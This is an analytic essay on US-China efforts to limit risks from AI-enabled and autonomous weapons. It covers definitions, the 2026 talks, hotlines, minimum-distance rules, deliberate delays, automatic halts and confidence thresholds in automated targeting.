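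The Pentagon plans to put its scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and to have it in initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What China would ban

In 2018, China told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. This sounds much stricter than the American position, since Washington has long opposed a new treaty. But China's definition is very narrow. A weapon counts only if it has all five of these features:

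- it is lethal
- no human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of conditions or targets
- it learns by itself and can exceed what people expected of it

An attack drone with a working recall button does not meet the third test, and one that strikes only radars does not meet the fourth. The ban would cover only weapons that met all five, which hardly any military would want. China could sign it and still build everything PLA Daily's writers have imagined, including the "cloud brain". The ban would not restrict development or production either. In 2022, China added a second category, "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should regulate but not prohibit.

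The United States defines autonomous weapons broadly but regulates them loosely, while China's strict rule applies to almost none of them. Neither country sets a minimum time for a decision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons.

### Declarations and summits

In February 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. Endorsing states promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The promises are not binding, and nobody inspects whether states keep them. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States left this out of the final text that November. A year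 later, Biden got Xi to agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The other forum is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States and China endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

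### The talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they promised another round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. That September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

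Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A day later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's summary of the summit also included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control", which is broader but vaguer than the 2024 statement.

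The next exchange was due in November. As of the 17th, neither government had announced a date or explained who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what to do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent wanted to discuss safety checks on advanced models and human authority over consequential decisions, but China did not mention either topic in its public summary.

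The channel may not cover the incidents most likely to start a war. Bessent described it as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's AI models. That would clearly include an American model breaking into a Chinese hospital's records. It might also include an American drone firing on a Chinese patrol boat because its software misread the boat's turn, but a finance ministry would be an odd choice to handle that.

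Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the September agreements have no verification or enforcement and leave both countries' forces unchanged. Lonergan therefore sees them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Most of the proposals below are of this kind. A proposal's value depends on what it slows down, whether each side can see that the other is complying, and what a country loses by adopting it alone.

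### An incidents agreement for machines

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and to use agreed signals. Officers from both sides met every year to review what had gone wrong. The navies could accept the agreement partly because it didn't limit how many ships either side could have.

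In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed something similar for autonomous craft in a report for the think tank CNAS. China and the United States agreed rules in 2014 for encounters between their ships and aircraft, but those rules were written for crews that can talk to each other by radio. The two countries have already had at least one incident involving an uncrewed craft. In December 2016, a Chinese navy boat picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines, within sight of its mother ship. China returned it five days later, after protests. The incident might have escalated if the drone had been armed and programmed to resist capture.

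The simplest rule would be a minimum distance, which would also give operators time to step in. Two uncrewed boats heading for each other at 10 metres a second each close at 20. If each must stop or turn when the other is three kilometres away, their operators have two and a half minutes. For two drones at 50 metres a second, the same distance gives only 30 seconds. Giving people five minutes would require six kilometres for the boats and 30 for the drones. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so the rule could work for boats but would leave drones little room to fly.

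Each side could check compliance with radar. Because the rule concerns what a boat does, neither side would have to know whether the other's boats are autonomous or remotely operated, or hand over any software. Adopting the rule alone is less attractive, because if American boats always turn away at three kilometres and Chinese boats don't, the Chinese can drive them out of any area they like. Like the 1972 agreement, the rule is for peacetime, when both sides want to avoid a fight, and it wouldn't stop a side that had decided to attack.

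### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow. The two governments set up a direct line the next year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviets that American aircraft were flying only to help the ship.

A hotline lets governments talk in whatever time they have, but it doesn't give them more time, so it is much more useful when combined with a delay. Each side can tell whether the other answers, but it can't check that what it hears is true. A government that has just fired on purpose could call and say it was an accident. A government loses little by being ready to answer before the other side is, but the line won't help much unless both are willing to use it.

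China and the United States have had a military hotline since 2008. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a call, but his Chinese counterpart refused. By late 2024, commanders in the region were talking again, and Biden and Xi agreed that these talks should continue. Kelly and co-authors want the two countries to talk about AI regularly before they need to in a crisis.

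An older agreement suggests how to set the missing threshold for alerts. In 1971, the Americans and Soviets agreed to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if something interfered with those systems, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. An officer on duty would find "a serious incident" much harder to apply than that test. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a technical fault could look like an attack.

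### Chinese suspicions and proposals

Chinese officials and scholars have long compared American ideas for guardrails, such as a hotline and a rulebook, to a seat belt for a speeding driver. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, while Chinese forces do not operate off California. China thinks there will be more American patrols if they become safer, and it sees the danger of an accident as one of the few things that might keep the Americans further away.

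Secrecy also protects the weaker side, which loses more if its opponent learns what its systems can't do. American supporters of talks sometimes reinforce this fear of exposure. The former officials whom Chow interviewed recommended AI safety talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That was probably a sensible way to persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese negotiators can read it too. At Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side also complained about American restrictions on its technology. Washington's attempt to deny China the chips to build AI makes it awkward for the two countries to discuss the risks they share.

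American officers, for their part, suspect that China treats crisis communication as a favour it can withdraw in a crisis. China broke off military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

In the 2021 paper, China asked major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and warned of "strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts". In July 2024, it proposed a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. The treaty would forbid a nuclear first strike rather than slow the decision to launch one. China says it has kept such a promise on its own since 1964, so it evidently considers the drawbacks acceptable. American officials object that nobody can verify a promise about intentions, and that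 allies such as Japan rely on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first. The first objection applies equally to the statement on human control that Washington welcomed four months later.

In December 2020, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who then led the Brookings Institution, published *Together, the U.S. and China Can Reduce the Risks from AI* in *Noema*. The article grew out of meetings between Brookings and Tsinghua University that began in 2019. Fu and Allen wanted the two countries to discuss which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, and to keep people supervising such weapons. A list of forbidden targets is easier to monitor than a general promise of restraint, because a country can tell when someone has hit its early-warning radar. But it finds out only after the attack and still can't tell whether AI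 chose the target.

### Delays on purpose

A government could also require certain decisions to take longer. For example, a commander who wants to strike a Chinese early-warning radar might have to get approval from two officials and then wait two hours.

The military objection is that a country invites attack if it delays when its opponents do not. An opponent who knows that the Americans will do nothing for two hours can use that time to destroy whatever it can. This would be a decisive objection to delaying every decision, because a low-flying missile may reach a ship in 25 seconds. But the delay can be limited to decisions that widen a war, such as attacking the mainland, so that a ship can still fire its interceptors at once.

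The military disadvantage of waiting depends on the target. A large radar or satellite ground station will still be there in two hours. These fixed sites are also among the targets most likely to make China fear for its nuclear forces, so delaying strikes on them adds a lot of safety for little military loss. Delay is harder to accept with mobile launchers, because they can drive off. If a quick counterstrike would destroy ten launchers that would each otherwise fire one more missile that day, waiting means ten more incoming missiles, two of which would get through defences that stop 80 percent. Yet some of those launchers may be DF-26s with nuclear warheads, which is the reason for waiting. A sensible rule might allow immediate fire at a launcher that has just attacked and require the delay for all others, though this would still put some nuclear missiles at risk.

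Verification is the weak point of proposals to limit speed. In 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim their strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Neither could see where the other's missiles were aimed, and both could have reversed the change within minutes. A delay written into software has the same problem, since engineers could show inspectors a two-hour timer and delete it soon afterward.

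Physical delays are more convincing. For decades, China kept most of its nuclear warheads away from its missiles, so a launch would have needed hours of visible preparation. China accepted this delay unilaterally, and for a long time it helped reassure other countries. China is now ending the delay for part of its force by loading missiles into silos, presumably because it fears losing them in a first strike. A country will keep a unilateral delay only as long as it believes its weapons would survive an attack before they could be launched.

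### Automatic halts

American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the market falls by 7 percent, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. The exchanges choose these thresholds in advance, so nobody has to notice the problem before trading stops. The much shorter pause in the flash crash of 2010 worked the same way.

No outside authority can halt two armies the way a stock exchange halts trading, but a military can build a halt into its own systems. Suppose American jamming software may respond to Chinese jamming three times on its own, then must hold its level until an officer approves a fourth response. If the Chinese software moves first and always responds to the latest American move, it makes its fourth move after the third American one. It then has nothing new to respond to, so the sequence ends after seven moves, compared with six if both sides had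 the same limit.

A halt, unlike a minimum distance, is therefore worth having even if the other side refuses to adopt one. It stops two programs from provoking each other, but it doesn't stop an opponent who is attacking on purpose. The opponent may also learn to trigger the halt. If three small provocations freeze American jammers, an opponent will start a planned attack with those provocations. Keeping the trigger secret would help prevent this, but then the other side can't know that the halt exists and gets no reassurance from it. Missile defences should probably be exempt from the halt.

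### Deciding before the fight

Delays and halts help only if a person is there to use the extra time. White (2026), deputy director of the Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that this person is disappearing. White describes three stages. First, software merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, as when an F-35 combines its sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, the software anticipates what the enemy may do. Finally, it predicts one outcome, attaches a confidence score and acts as soon as the score passes a set level. White calls this "predict-act" and cites the Aegis and Iron Dome air defences as existing examples.

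In such a system, a person's only real decision is made beforehand, when choosing how certain the software must be before it acts. White wants commanders to demand near certainty in a murky crisis, where a wrong shot could start a war, and to accept less in fast defence, where delay could get the ship sunk. When the software is unsure, it should default to a defensive action or to doing nothing. White also wants circuit breakers that alert commanders to possible deception, teams that try to fool their own side's AI, and random checks in which staff reconstruct a machine's plan by hand. These checks would help counter the automation bias that Johnson describes, if staff have time for them.

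A confidence score may be misleading. One reader who replied to White called confidence "calcified history", the product of training data and assumptions from months or years earlier. Suppose the software was trained on exercises in which half of all approaching drones were attacking, but in the real crisis only one approach in 1,000 is an attack. A commander who sets the threshold at 99 percent may think this is cautious, but an attack warning reported at 99 percent confidence will be wrong about ten times out of eleven. This is because real attacks are so rare, which is also why most early-warning alarms are false.

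A military gives up little by adopting White's settings alone, since a commander can keep a low level for missile defence and change the others at any time. That flexibility also means they don't reassure an opponent. China can't see the levels, and even if it could, it would have no reason to trust that they would stay the same.

Somebody also has to decide when a murky crisis has become fast defence, and then lower the level. A carrier's crew facing unidentified drones would have only seconds to decide, and White was trying to avoid such rushed decisions. A president could allow only Washington to make the change, but if the ship lost its link to Washington, it would have to face an attack with settings meant for calm conditions.
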